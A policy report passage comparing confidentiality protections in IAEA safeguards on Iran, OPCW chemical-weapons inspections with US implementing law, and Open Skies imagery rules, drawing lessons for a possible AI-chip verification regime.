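The IAEA, an organisation of member states based in Vienna, handled the nuclear side of Iraq's disarmament and has the written confidentiality rules that UNSCOM lacked. Its inspectors check that governments haven't moved uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories into weapons, work the agency calls "safeguards". Iran says that Israel and the United States use what the inspectors learn to decide what to bomb. Nobody has publicly proved this, but the rules leave governments free to do much of this without a leak.

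### What the agreements protect

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and to accept safeguards. Each state signs its own agreement with the IAEA, based on the agency's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The model allows safeguards "for the exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. This purpose limit is much tighter than anything in US export law.

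Paragraph 5 of the model also bars the Agency from passing what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except its governing Board and the staff who need the information for safeguards work. The Board and staff may receive only what the Agency needs to do its job. The Board may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the states concerned agree.

Other paragraphs limit what the Agency collects. It may require only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a building's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study the drawings in that country and leave them there. Under a similar rule of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, companies can ask the government not to send sensitive documents to the Agency. A chip agreement could treat rack layouts the same way.

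A state can also reject an inspector at any time, and the model agreement doesn't require it to give a reason. The Agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Board can consider the matter.

The Statute, the treaty that founded the IAEA in 1957, forbids staff to take outside instructions or disclose confidential information. A staff regulation extends the duty of confidentiality beyond their employment.

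Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which the Agency drew up in 1997 after learning that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from ordinary inspections. The Protocol gives inspectors access to more places. In return, states can request managed access, and the Agency must keep a "stringent regime" for protecting confidential information, including procedures for handling alleged breaches. Iran applied the Protocol voluntarily from January 2016 until February 2021.

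| Point | Rule | Where it leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Verifying that nuclear material has not gone into weapons | Binds the Agency, not governments that read its reports |
| Access | The Board, and staff who need the information | In practice, reports reach all member states |
| Retention | No general deletion date in the model agreement | Design information can stay on file for decades |
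| Oversight | The Board, which hears periodic reports on secrecy | No independent body rules on alleged leaks |
| Exceptions | The Board must report non-compliance to all members and the UN | A state under suspicion loses much of its secrecy |
| Consequences of breach | Discipline for staff | Nothing for governments |

### Who reads the reports

Inspectors bring back measurements, photographs and dust samples. The Agency sends the samples to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so the chemists don't know where the samples came from. Analysts in Vienna compare the results with what the inspected state declared, and the detailed files are supposed to stay with those analysts. The Director General then reports to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 governments.

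Many more people can read these reports. Iran complained about this in a letter to Grossi, which the Agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). According to the letter, the Agency distributes reports through a website, GovAtom, with more than 1,000 users from all member states, including some who no longer work at their country's mission. Paragraph 5 mentions the Board but not the wider membership, so Iran's objection has a good basis in the text. Israel belongs to the Agency, though it never joined the NPT, so if Iran described GovAtom correctly, Israeli officials could read the reports on Iran.

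Journalists often get the Agency's confidential safeguards reports within hours. The Agency circulated one on Iran on 13 November 2026, and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described it that day. The Iranian news site Tabnak then published what it presented as the text, which it said it had obtained exclusively, in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran's government has complained about leaks of such reports since 2005. The Agency also posts older reports on its website, including its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which still has "For official use only" printed at the top.

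Iran argues in its letter that the Agency may publish only summaries, and only with Iran's consent. Iran objects to reports that give quantities in grams and describe how it builds and runs its facilities. Its argument about publication is serious because the consent rule is in the agreement. But the Board could hardly decide from a short summary whether a state was hiding something. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, the Statute requires it to inform all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

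The duty of secrecy also falls only on the Agency. A safeguards agreement is between the Agency and the inspected state, so another government that reads a report has made no promise to the inspected state. Iran replies that the Board is an organ of the Agency and its members share the Agency's duties. That argument is fairly strong against publication, which requires a Board decision, but much weaker against a foreign ministry that reads what its own ambassador sends home. No clause in the model agreement stops that ministry from passing the report to an air force.

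Penalties are weak even for staff. The Protocol requires procedures for breaches but sets no punishment. The Director General can dismiss an employee, or lift the employee's legal immunity so that a court can hear a case, but dismissal means little to someone who has retired. In its letter, Iran asked for an investigation of Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department, but did not say what he had disclosed. No public finding supports the complaint. Iran also proposed a commission to settle disputes over confidentiality, like the one under the chemical weapons treaty, but the Agency does not appear to have created one.

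### Recordings that stayed in Iran

A 2015 nuclear deal gave the Agency's inspectors extra access in Iran in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran's parliament later ordered an end to the extra access unless the sanctions were lifted. In February 2021, two days before the deadline, the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed to a temporary arrangement in Tehran. The Agency's cameras would keep filming, but Iran would hold the recordings for up to three months. Iran would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions and erase them if it did not.

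This arrangement is attractive to a state that fears secondary use, because nobody abroad can see the footage while it is recent, and two-year-old footage of a workshop is of little help in planning a bombing. The Agency could still hope to fill the gap in its records later. The two sides extended the arrangement by a month in May. In September, after it had expired, they agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the memory cards, which would stay in Iran, sealed by both sides.

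In June 2021, saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The attack destroyed one of the Agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another. Iran removed all four, and the recording from the destroyed camera was never found. Iran suggested that the attackers might have used the cameras to prepare the sabotage, which the Agency denied. Grossi later showed reporters one of the devices and explained that it couldn't transmit pictures. Iran didn't agree to new cameras until December, so the Agency lost about six months of monitoring over an unproven accusation.

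The arrangement collapsed in June 2022. The Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran told the Agency to remove 27 cameras. Talks on reviving the 2015 deal failed, and Iran never handed over the recordings, so the Agency couldn't determine how many centrifuges Iran had built in the meantime.

Iran's custody of the information protected its secrets, but left the Agency with nothing to use when political relations broke down. Chip owners could hold location logs under a similar double seal, but the agreement would need a way to open them that didn't depend on resolving a larger political dispute. For example, an independent panel could have the logs opened if it decided that a particular shipment looked suspicious.

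### Intelligence that governments supply

Under Article VIII of the Statute, members should also give the Agency any information they judge would help it. Inspectors who only measure declared uranium will not find a secret plant, so they need tips. The countries with the best satellites and spies can supply the most.

North Korea objected early on to the Agency's use of intelligence from other states. In 1992 the Agency's samples contradicted what North Korea had declared about its plutonium. The following February, the Board looked at American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste, and the Agency demanded access. North Korea accused it of acting on information from a hostile state and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The charge was weak, because the Agency's own samples had raised the question first, but North Korea still used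 it as a reason to refuse inspectors.

Intelligence has played a larger part in Iran's case. From 2005 the United States and other governments gave the Agency documents that described work on a nuclear weapon. Iran called them forgeries. Some of these governments would not let the Agency give Iran copies, so Iran had to answer accusations based on papers it couldn't fully examine. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near the city. Inspectors who took samples there the next year found particles of processed uranium, which Iran never explained to the Agency's satisfaction.

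The Agency handled the Turquzabad tip about as well as it could, testing the claim itself and relying on the samples rather than on Israel's word. But Israel, which was sabotaging Iran's programme, had helped choose where inspectors looked. UNMOVIC's one-way rule wouldn't have prevented this, since governments still chose which tips to send. A chip inspectorate that depended on American intelligence would probably investigate China more often than America's allies, even if every inspector were fair.

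Turquzabad was among the unresolved cases behind a Board resolution of 12 June 2025, which declared that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day. TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief* reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman called the resolution a "final pretext" and told Grossi he had made the Agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression". This accusation doesn't involve a leak. The resolution probably made the attack easier to defend in public but is unlikely to have caused it, since Israel's prime minister said afterwards that he had ordered preparations in November 2024.

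### The accusations of 2025

Iran also alleged actual leaks. In June 2025 an Iranian outlet published documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel, presenting them as proof that Grossi cooperated with the Israelis. Israel Hayom's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence in them. One was an Israeli request to meet Grossi when he chaired a group of countries that coordinates nuclear exports. Another was an exchange about a university panel between Israel's ambassador and a man called "Ali", who the Iranian outlet said, without substantiation, represented the Agency. Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and not a neutral source. But a request for a meeting is ordinary diplomacy, and neither document, as described, shows that Israel received inspection data.

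A graver charge is that the Agency identified scientists whom Israel then killed. Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief*, an article sympathetic to Iran, repeats the charge and adds that Grossi has denied it. At least two of the names had been public for years. A 2007 Security Council sanctions list included Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, and mentioned that the Agency had asked to interview Fakhrizadeh. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and an Israeli strike killed Abbasi-Davani in June 2025. The list shows that information from inspections can end up in a document that anyone may read and use, though it doesn't show how anyone chose those targets.

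The Agency's reports have the same problem. The November 2026 text that Tabnak published describes regular vehicle traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The Agency saw the vehicles in commercial satellite images, which an air force could also have done, but the report also states what the tunnels had held. In March 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna objected when Grossi said in Washington that a new enrichment plant at Isfahan was underground, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*.

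Some information has certainly leaked, though most known leaks involve documents that governments had already received. In July 2016, for instance, a diplomat gave reporters Iran's confidential plan for expanding enrichment, which Iran had sent to the Agency. Journalists also frequently describe restricted reports, so somebody must pass them on, but it is unclear from the coverage whether that is an employee or a delegation.

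The best-documented mistake by inspectors happened in May 2025, when two of them accidentally travelled to Vienna with papers containing design information about Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow. The Agency promptly returned the papers and gave assurances that nothing had been compromised, according to a summary of the Agency's reports by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran. In August Iran withdrew both inspectors' authorisation.

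American aircraft bombed Fordow about a month after the mistake, so Iran's anger is understandable. No public evidence connects the papers to the raid. The top US general, Dan Caine, told reporters that American analysts had been studying Fordow since 2009, including its ventilation shafts. A drawing might still have been useful to them, but they clearly had other sources on the plant.

Iran's parliament approved a law suspending cooperation with the Agency on 25 June 2025, the day after the fighting stopped, and the president signed it on 2 July. The law demanded security for nuclear sites and scientists and made inspections depend on the Supreme National Security Council. Grossi answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The model text supports him, because it keeps an agreement in force for as long as the state is a party to the NPT.

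The suspension was partial. By late February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant still under construction, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. It kept them out of the bombed sites. The accusations weren't the only reason the Agency lost access. It had stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and at the end of June 2025, after the fighting, it decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety.

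### Inspections in 2026

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for renewed inspections in Cairo in September 2025. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, including its location. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under the Agency's supervision. Iran was apparently still willing to accept inspectors it had accused of helping its enemies if it got enough in return. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

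Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Over the next quarter, the Agency inspected only the Bushehr power plant. It still hadn't seen the new Isfahan plant, which Iran had told it about on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began.

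Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated the claim that Grossi passes secrets to Iran's enemies in an interview in November, according to Al-Ahed News' *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries*, which gives no evidence for the claim.

Iran made a better argument in its statement to member states that month. It said there was no "solid guarantee" that information from inspections, which the United States would learn as a member of the Board, "would not be used for further attacks" (reported in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The argument describes the rules accurately, and it holds even if nobody at the Agency misbehaves. Before the 2025 war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The Board wants to know where that uranium is, and any government considering bombing it would want the same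 information. The United States was also offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran cited the reward in a letter to the Agency and asked it to ensure that nobody disclosed or misused what inspectors learned.

The four Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Their suspicion is also reasonable, because a state could use uranium that inspectors can't find to bargain or to build a bomb. In September they praised the Agency as independent and impartial in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The praise was unlikely to reassure Iran, because the United States, one of the four, is also one of the countries that bombed it.

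The Agency could offer to verify the uranium on site and tell the Board only whether all of it was there. This would extend the existing rule on sensitive design drawings to locations. The Board would have to accept less detail than it has asked for. Satellites could also follow the inspectors' cars, so the location might not stay secret for long. A chip inspectorate could likewise report that all of a country's 10,000 chips were in place without giving their addresses, though large data centres are hard to hide anyway.

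Iran can reject individual inspectors without giving a reason, so it doesn't need to prove a leak to keep them out. In 2023 it barred several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors at once, and Grossi could do little except protest. Tighter secrecy would not be enough to restore access now. On 29 November 2026 Eslami said the Agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Russia and China had joined Iran that month in asking for guarantees against further attacks, but the Agency has no power to give such guarantees.

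## Chemical weapons inspections and the protection of confidential information

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague already has the kind of confidentiality commission that Iran wanted at the IAEA. The OPCW carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Some ingredients of nerve gas and mustard gas also go into pesticides, plastics and ink, so inspectors visit ordinary factories as well as military depots. Most of these factories belong to private companies with trade secrets to protect, so the treaty is the closest precedent for inspecting private data centres. The treaty's secrecy rules are stricter than the IAEA's, but the American law that implements it lets officials reuse companies' information widely within the United States.

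### The Confidentiality Annex

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, first limits what the OPCW collects. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and may not record information unrelated to the treaty that they come across by chance. Photographs and plans that they need for only one site can be kept locked up there.

Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that a leak could harm that state or the treaty. Staff classify it as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Employees may see it only if their work requires it, and each job description specifies how much access the job needs. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance for confidential information about its sites.

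The OPCW may publish general information if its member states approve. It may release any information with the consent of the state concerned, and because only the state has to consent, a government could agree to release a company's data without asking the company. Without that consent, the OPCW may release confidential information only through procedures that its members have approved, and only as far as the treaty requires.

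All member states routinely receive each other's declarations of chemicals and factories, and each government must protect this information according to how it is classified. Under Article VII of the Convention, a government may use information it receives in confidence from the OPCW only in connection with its rights and duties under the treaty. A foreign ministry that passed a confidential declaration to the air force to help choose targets would therefore break the treaty. The IAEA's model agreement has no such rule for governments that read the agency's reports. Article VII doesn't, however, cover what a government collects from its own companies before reporting to the OPCW.

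The OPCW's Director-General must investigate when there are sufficient signs of a breach of confidentiality or when a member state alleges one. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity so that a court can hear the case. The duty of secrecy continues after an employee leaves. The OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff.

Disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality go to the Confidentiality Commission, which can also hear a dispute between two states if both agree. Its 20 members serve as individual experts, according to the OPCW, and those elected in 2023 included nominees from Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Britain. A company can't bring a case itself, so it depends on its government to do so. No decision by the Commission appears to be public.

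### A challenge inspection, step by step

Most inspections are routine visits to declared sites. A state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, which can cover any site in the suspected country, including an undeclared private factory. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the timetable for these inspections.

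| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW tells the host state which site it will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| The host proposes a different boundary, if it objects to the one requested | 24 hours after arrival |
| The host brings the team to the edge of the site | 36 hours after arrival |
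| The host lets the team inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| The team finishes | After 84 hours of inspection, unless the host agrees to more |

The request must explain the suspicion and the information behind it. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member governments, can block an abusive request if three-quarters of them vote to do so. Nobody from the accusing or the accused country may serve on the team, a rule that would have excluded many of the seconded experts UNSCOM relied on.

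If the host disagrees with the boundary the inspectors request, it can propose a larger one that contains all of the requested area. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary becomes final, but the inspectors keep their right of access to the requested area. Meanwhile, they can check vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search people or private cars. These checks may be adequate for bulky chemical equipment, but an employee could carry a data centre's storage drives out in a coat pocket.

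The next step is managed access, in which the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can make the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products.

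In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use its right to protect national security as a way to conceal a violation.

Suppose a factory makes a pesticide by a secret process and covers the control panel. The inspectors take a sample from the vat, and their instrument reports only that it found no listed chemicals. They can rule out nerve agent in that vat without learning the recipe. This would be harder in a data centre, because a company that logged off its computers might hide what the inspectors had come to check. An AI agreement would need a similarly restricted test, such as a trusted device that reports only whether a training run exceeded a limit.

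The inspectors must discard any material that turns out to be irrelevant. This usefully limits retention, but the accusing state may also send an observer, who can contact their embassy throughout the inspection. The team must keep the observer informed of its findings. The host can refuse to admit an observer, although the final report will record the refusal. An admitted observer sees only the parts of the site that the host allows.

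The inspectors have up to 72 hours after they return to submit a preliminary report, which the accusing state receives soon afterward. The host can ask the OPCW to remove unrelated secrets from the draft final report, which may arrive as late as 20 days after the inspection. By then, the accusing state may already have read those secrets in the preliminary report, unless the OPCW removed them first.

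No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and none appears to have done so since. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued for one after an attack killed about 43 people in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty in its early years but never requested a challenge inspection. Governments may not want to reveal their intelligence, or may fear that inspectors who find nothing will appear to clear the accused. Inspectors have practised managed access in exercises but have never used it in a challenge inspection of a government accused of cheating.

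### How American law reuses the information

In 1998, Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty. Its reporting and routine inspection rules do not apply to some companies. For example, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* exempts substances that contain less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical, a category that includes several ingredients of nerve agents. A chip law could likewise exempt small clusters.

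Under section 6744, in the same chapter of the U.S. Code, nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the confidential business information that other companies must provide. But the section requires that this information be "disclosed to other Federal agencies for enforcement of this chapter or any other law". It also requires disclosure in relevant legal proceedings, with as much secrecy as the proceedings allow.

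Under the treaty, a company in Ohio might have to report how much of a listed chemical it used last year. If the figure suggests that the company lied on its tax return or broke pollution rules, section 6744 requires officials to share it with the agencies that enforce those laws. The Confidentiality Annex doesn't prevent this, because its rules on release bind the OPCW, and Article VII covers only what governments receive from the OPCW. A treaty with confidentiality rules thus gave the US government new data about its own companies, and Congress let agencies use that data for other domestic purposes.

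ECRA's confidentiality rule allows agencies outside export enforcement to receive files case by case, whereas section 6744 requires disclosure by using the word "shall". Congress may have had a good reason, since a company shouldn't be able to hide evidence of a crime by reporting it under a treaty. But the clause is much broader than that reason requires, because "any other law" includes minor regulations as well as serious crimes. The clause mentions enforcement and not intelligence, but the section's main ban covers only public requests for information, so the ban wouldn't clearly stop an intelligence agency from reading the file.

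The national-interest exception gives companies more protection than ECRA's does. The government must disclose any information whose disclosure it determines is in the national interest, but it normally has to notify the company 30 days in advance. If the company objects, it gets a hearing, and the government must announce its decision at least ten days before the planned release. Officials can skip the notice if it would conflict with national security or law-enforcement needs. Under a 1999 executive order (reproduced on GovInfo), the State Department decides whether disclosure is in the national interest, in coordination with the Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy departments.

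The notice duty applies only to disclosures under the national-interest exception. A company would therefore usually learn that the government planned to publish its formula, but section 6744 wouldn't require anyone to tell the company if another agency received the formula to enforce an unrelated law.

| Point | Confidentiality Annex and related treaty rules | Section 6744 and related US rules |
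|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Checking compliance with the Convention | Includes enforcement of "any other law" |
| Access | OPCW staff who need it; governments receive declarations | Federal agencies; congressional committees on request |
| Retention | Irrelevant material from challenge inspections must go; no general deletion date | No limit |
| Oversight | Yearly report to member states; Confidentiality Commission | No required audit of sharing between agencies |
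| Exceptions | Consent of the state concerned | National-interest disclosure, usually after notice |
| Consequences of breach | Discipline and possible loss of immunity | Prison for unlawful disclosure; sanctions for foreign leaks |

American law is much tougher on foreigners who leak confidential information. An official or OPCW staff member who knowingly makes a prohibited disclosure can get up to five years in prison. A company that loses secrets through an inspector can sue the US government, which may not claim its usual immunity. If the company shows a plausible case, the government must disprove it. This right to sue makes up for much of the OPCW's exemption from liability.

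The government can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. If a court has held the United States liable for a leaker's actions, the law requires sanctions of at least ten years on the leaker and at least five years on any foreign government that knowingly helped, although the President can waive the sanctions on governments. UNSCOM had nothing comparable. But these penalties don't restrain federal agencies from sharing information with each other under section 6744, because that sharing is lawful.

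### Warrants, escorts and samples

The US government must ask a company's permission before an inspection. The company may refuse for any reason, and officials then need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court had already required warrants for workplace-safety inspections that an employer refused, but officials could get one without evidence that the particular employer had broken the law.

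Congress used a similar standard for routine chemical inspections. A judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows that the site is subject to inspection, that the OPCW chose it properly and that the visit has a permitted purpose. The warrant must specify the areas and documents it covers. For most kinds of plant, the government must also show that the site hasn't had more than one routine inspection that year, according to the text at GovInfo.

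In the United States, a challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, and therefore probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. A rival government's suspicion may not be enough. The treaty lets a host country take account of its constitutional limits on searches, but the host must still try to resolve the accusation in another way. If applied to AI chips, these rules would protect a data centre in Virginia from a treaty inspection, but would do little to protect an American-owned one in Malaysia.

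The US President can refuse an inspection of any US facility by determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected country shield sensitive equipment and information, but doesn't give it a general right to keep inspectors out. If every member claimed that right, a country making chemical weapons could also refuse inspections.

Another part of the law, reproduced by GovInfo, requires an FBI agent to accompany the inspectors on each visit, except at plants that destroy US chemical weapons. It bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace-safety agency from attending. Inspectors may not examine research, pricing, personnel or environmental-compliance data unless the treaty requires it. Congress evidently worried that a treaty visit would turn into a pollution inspection. Yet under section 6744, officials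 who did attend could pass what they learned to the environmental agency to enforce pollution law.

Samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. This makes secret formulas harder for other countries to discover, but a state accused of cheating could use such a rule to control where the evidence goes. A chip agreement would involve a similar choice about copies of an AI model or its training logs. Keeping them on site would protect the company, but foreign inspectors would have to trust computers in the host country unless they could bring their own.

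### Leaks and an attempted theft

The OPCW conducted more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, including visits to over 2,000 industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. The best-documented confidentiality breach did not involve a factory.

In 2018 the OPCW investigated the attack on Douma. In May 2019 a website critical of the inquiry published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found there. The OPCW appointed outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concludes that two former inspectors committed serious, deliberate breaches.

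The report calls them Inspectors A and B. Inspector A gave university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files and exchanged drafts with them through his personal Gmail account. Inspector B continued to discuss confidential material with OPCW staff after he left. Both men refused to cooperate, and the investigators didn't find enough evidence that either had sent the assessment to the website. The OPCW responded with more training, annual statements by staff and a review of its rules. The report doesn't announce a penalty for either man.

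The case was also a scientific dispute. In a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), a former inspector denied being a whistleblower and said the questions about Douma should be settled "through the rigors of science and engineering". The OPCW replied in its report that Inspector A had seen only part of the evidence. In 2023 its investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped the cylinders. That supports the OPCW's account of the attack, but staff who disagree with a finding still need a way to object internally, or some will take their objections outside the organization. A chip inspectorate could let its staff appeal to scientists cleared to read the whole file.

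A foreign intelligence service also tried to steal information directly. On 13 April 2018, six days after the Douma attack, Dutch military intelligence stopped four officers from Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018) reports that they had parked a car full of electronic equipment at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The day before the officers were stopped, the OPCW had confirmed which nerve agent was used to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England.

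The Netherlands expelled the men and announced the operation in October. American prosecutors charged them the same day, while Russia denied wrongdoing. As a treaty member, Russia had promised to respect the OPCW's confidentiality rules, but it took Dutch and British intelligence agencies to stop the attempt. The Annex protects against hackers mainly by keeping information away from headquarters, since hackers who break into a network in The Hague can't take a floor plan locked in a factory's safe.

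### Why so few breaches are known

Thousands of inspections have led to few known leaks, which is some evidence that the rules work. If inspectors had regularly sold formulas to competitors, chemical companies would probably have complained publicly, and their governments would have had reason to support them.

But a company can lose a secret without finding out. If a competitor launches a similar product five years later, the company may not be able to tell whether the competitor bought the process from an inspector or developed it independently. The Douma breach became public because someone published a document, which a spy or a competitor would avoid doing. Spies may also be less interested in many factory declarations than in an up-to-date map of a country's AI chips, so a chip inspectorate should expect more attempts to obtain its files.

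Almost nothing is publicly known about how often US agencies use section 6744 to enforce other laws, and the section doesn't require them to publish a count. The President already has to send Congress a yearly report on the treaty's inspections in the United States. Congress could require that report to include how often officials shared companies' information with other agencies and which laws those agencies wanted to enforce.

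## Treaty rules on Open Skies images and New START telemetry

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members photograph each other's territory from the air but, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, limits what governments may do with each other's information. Under Article IX, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), data from the flights "shall be used exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". This limit binds whole governments, including their intelligence services. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, had no such clause. Its negotiators protected secrets mainly by limiting what each side handed over.

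### How an observation flight works

NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the Open Skies treaty in 1992, and it took effect ten years later. A member that wants to fly over another gives at least 72 hours' notice before arriving. It then shows the host a flight plan, normally at least 24 hours before the flight begins. The plan can cover any point in the country. The host may propose changes for safety but can't put a site off limits. In August 2017, for example, a Russian aircraft lawfully flew over the Pentagon. Each member must accept a yearly quota of flights, originally 42 for the United States and two for Portugal.

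The treaty also limits what the aircraft can record. Ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two neighbouring objects still appear separate, may be no finer than 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for heat sensors and three metres for radar. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry. The sensors must be commercially available to all members. The aircraft may not carry equipment for collecting radio signals, apart from what it needs to fly and run its sensors, so hidden receivers like those reported in UNSCOM's relay stations would break the treaty. The host can inspect the aircraft, put monitors on board, or insist on supplying its own aircraft.

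The crew may not transmit pictures during the flight. Afterwards they seal the film in front of both sides, and the side that doesn't develop it may send officials to watch. The host can have a copy, and so can any other member that asks for one, but that member must tell the host. These rules are strict until a government receives its copy, after which the main protection is the sentence in Article IX.

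That sentence depends on "the purposes of this Treaty", and the treaty has no single list of them. Its preamble mentions openness about military activities, checks on other arms control agreements, conflict prevention, crisis management and possibly environmental protection. A defence ministry could therefore study a neighbour's troop movements for months and plausibly call it crisis management, but it would find it much harder to justify planning to bomb a power station that way.

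### The targeting accusation

In May 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. One of his reasons was that Russia appeared to be using the images to plan strikes on critical infrastructure in America and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons. He gave no public evidence for this. Vincent Stewart, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had raised a similar worry to Congress in 2016, saying that the flights gave Russia valuable basic intelligence on bases, ports and infrastructure.

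Russia denied breaking the treaty. Alexander Grushko, a deputy foreign minister, accused Washington of presenting technical disagreements as violations. The United States had flown over Russia well over twice as often as Russia flew over the United States, so Russia could have made the same accusation.

The US government's formal findings of violation concerned Russia's limits on where other members could fly. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. It also barred flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty sets that distance for borders with non-members. Georgia is a member, but Russia, unlike nearly all other countries, recognises the two regions as independent states. The US doesn't appear to have formally accused Russia of breaching the use clause. That would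 have been hard to prove, because taking the pictures was legal and the alleged misuse would have happened inside a Russian planning office.

Outside analysts disagreed about how much the pictures added to satellite images. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) describes a dispute over Russia's request to fit digital sensors to its Tu-154 aircraft. Some critics thought the sensors would let Russia gather more precise intelligence than other members. Others replied that the gain was minimal because every member could buy the data. The United States let an aircraft with the new sensors fly in June 2016.

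By 2020 companies were also selling satellite images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, so Russian planners could get pictures of American ports without Open Skies flights. Aircraft still have some advantages because they can fly under cloud and photograph buildings from the side, and Russia had fewer good spy satellites than the United States. The flights probably gave Russia some useful intelligence, but the argument that they enabled strikes is weak.

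### The guarantees Russia wanted

The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. The United States could no longer request images, but most of the remaining members were NATO allies that regularly exchanged intelligence with it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that month that the United States was pressing its allies to promise it images of Russia.

Russia asked the other members for written guarantees that they would not pass data from flights over Russia to the United States. It also wanted them to promise not to block Russian flights over American bases on their territory. Western members replied that they would keep to the treaty, which already had rules on data, but declined the separate guarantees.

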